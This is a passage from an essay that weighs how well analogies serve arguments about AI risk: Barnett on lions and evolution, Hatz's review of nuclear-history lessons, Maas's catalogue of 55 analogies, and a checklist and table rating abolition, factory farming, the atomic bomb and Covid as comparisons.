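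Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies for the feeling they produce. Cotra's lion cub and baby chimpanzee are frightening, and a golden retriever would not be. Another popular comparison is with human evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Some people infer that training an AI to pursue a goal may leave it with a different one. Barnett asks why they don't compare AI training to a person's learning within one lifetime. He cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who objects that modern people are not ancient people in a new setting. Each generation learns from its own surroundings, so the change in human behaviour is unlike what happens when a company trains one system and then uses it somewhere else.

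Barnett says analogies can be used to explain an idea, to convey a picture, or as examples in a reference class for estimating how often something happens. He thinks the first two uses usually make bad arguments, and that the third is weak unless someone searches for all the relevant cases and includes those that favour the other side.

His critics answered that an analogy should be judged by the specific point it makes. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison is useful even though fields and strings differ in other ways. Future AI will be like aliens in some ways and unlike them in others, so we can't judge the analogy "AI is like an alien" until someone says what it is supposed to show. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* makes a similar point about the argument that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than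 good. For that argument to work, AI only has to be like cigarettes in the ways that justify regulating them.

Another reply was that Barnett has no clear alternative. He expects AI systems to develop within human society, learn from human data and share many human concepts. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, though he acknowledges that it is not an argument. But the systems in dispute don't exist yet, and extrapolating from today's chatbots also assumes that future systems will resemble them. Few people think they know what an alien would do, so a familiar comparison can make people more overconfident than a strange one.

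These replies are right about arguments that something is possible. One lion raised by people is enough to show that a gentle cub can become a dangerous adult. Barnett is right about arguments that something is likely, because those also require counting the animals that stay gentle, such as dogs. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison can show a possibility, so much of the disagreement is about what speakers intend and how their audiences understand them. One of his critics sensibly suggested offering a rival analogy alongside one's own and explaining why the rival fits less well.

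### What the nuclear comparison can supply

The comparison with nuclear weapons has received more scholarly attention than most. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language works that used nuclear history, theory or institutions to draw lessons for AI. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the references of the works she chose. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The remaining 43 covered the early development of nuclear technology, military strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

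Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with many uses, which private companies develop and anyone can copy. Hatz concludes that many of the 43 works are useful anyway, because they do not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. They use nuclear history in three ways:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers avoid a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
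- It supplies cautions. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty which locks in one country's lead would also look unfair to its rivals.
- It widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Powerful countries did once consider giving up control of their most important weapon, so a proposal for international control of AI is not absurd.

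Concepts borrowed from history require the least similarity between the past and present cases, because people can test them without relying on the comparison. Stafford and colleagues built a model of AI competition from theories of arms races and patent races. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Whether that happens in reality depends on how AI companies behave, not on physical similarities between chips and uranium.

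A historical case used as a caution must resemble the present more closely than Hatz's conclusion suggests. The lesson from the Baruch Plan applies to AI only if today's governments would distrust a similar plan for a similar reason. This could be true even if the two technologies are very different, but someone has to check, as Bartha would require.

The method also favours a positive answer, because Hatz chose works that set out to derive lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations. Her review is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but it does not measure how often the resulting advice is sound.

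Some of the most useful works focus on how the two cases differ. Sastry and colleagues propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs, because few companies can make the chips. They also point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a developer can release a finished AI model for others to use. Chip controls would do much less to stop people from using a model they already had.

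Hatz also reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in their study of the Baruch Plan, raised the difficulty of having only one case. Negotiations over the plan failed amid growing Cold War hostility, secrecy, fears for national sovereignty and political manoeuvring in Washington. With a single case, nobody can tell whether the plan would have succeeded without one of these. Ord makes the related point that history never shows what would have happened otherwise.

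One case can show that something is possible, but showing why it happened takes more evidence. It can help to compare groups that were alike in one way and different in another, such as the Quakers in Pennsylvania and Barbados, who shared a religion but not an economy. Historians of technology could look for similar pairs, such as two inventions that frightened experts equally but that governments treated differently.

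### How many other comparisons are available

The atomic bomb and slavery are two of many analogies used in arguments about AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it or what side effects it has. They include a brain, an alien, autocomplete, a weapon and a pollutant. They also include a slave, meaning that humans should own and direct AI completely. This comparison puts AI in the place of the enslaved, whereas Elmore used slavery to accuse the people who build AI.

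Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes policymakers think of rivalry between states and the spread of dangerous technology, while comparing it to electricity makes them think of industry, jobs and who gets the benefits. The choice of analogy can also have legal consequences. If US courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may escape liability for false statements, but if they treat it as an author of content, the maker may have to pay.

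Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the "virus" group chose policing too. Other researchers later failed to find the effect, so the power of a single metaphor is uncertain. A comparison that officials repeat for years may matter more. The US military spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea, and Maas thinks this helped expand the military's role in computer security.

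He warns that any one analogy hides the alternatives, may leave out an important trait of a technology or suggest one it lacks, and can stop people from understanding the technology on its own terms. He does not rank the 55 analogies because he thinks a metaphor can only be more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors, but a historical argument that ends in a factual prediction can be wrong.

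### A checklist and four comparisons

These tests overlap, and most of them reduce to a few questions:

1. What exactly is the speaker trying to show, and which of the five claims of urgency does it support?
2. In the past case, what connected the shared feature to the outcome?
3. Does the same connection hold for AI, or does some difference break it?
4. Is the lesson true of the past case, or does it depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise?
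5. If the claim is about likelihood, is the shared feature more common among true alarms than false ones?
6. Which comparison would an opponent choose, and why is it worse?
7. What fact about AI would make the speaker give up the comparison?

Dobie's newspaper column, which likened the AI executives' plea to the Russell–Einstein manifesto, does poorly on several of these. Both groups had expert knowledge of a technology, which is partly why the 1955 signatories deserved a hearing. But they also deserved one because tests had already shown the power of hydrogen bombs, whereas no test has shown that AI can end humanity. An opponent might cite Teller or the swine flu advisers, experts who were wrong. The column still supports Dobie's modest conclusion that people should listen.

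In the table, "yes" means the comparison can inform the claim if the condition in the last column holds. "A little" means the comparison shows only that something can happen, or gives weak evidence.

| Past case | Large | Likely enough | Soon | Preventable by acting now | Ours to prevent | What must also be true of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | No | No | No | A little | Yes | AI companies depend on the work, money or approval of the people addressed |
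| Factory farming | A little | No | No | A little | Yes | People go along with conduct that they themselves think is wrong |
| Atomic bomb | A little | Only how high a risk is high enough | A little | A little | No | Experts can foresee the danger, and early action can affect it |
| Covid | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Capabilities compound, and people can use extra time to make AI safer |

Some of these marks are debatable. The bomb gets "a little" under "soon" because less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. That shows how quickly a theoretical danger can become real, but not how quickly the danger from AI will. Abolition gets "a little" under "preventable" because the campaigners succeeded, but slowly and with some luck. Someone who thinks scientists have a special duty to control what they invent could reasonably give the bomb a "yes" under "ours".

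The column for "likely enough" is nearly empty because people remember these four cases as real dangers or real wrongs. Adding more such cases would not fill it. Replacing them with Y2K, swine flu and Ehrlich's famines would not fill it either, because people remember those as false alarms.
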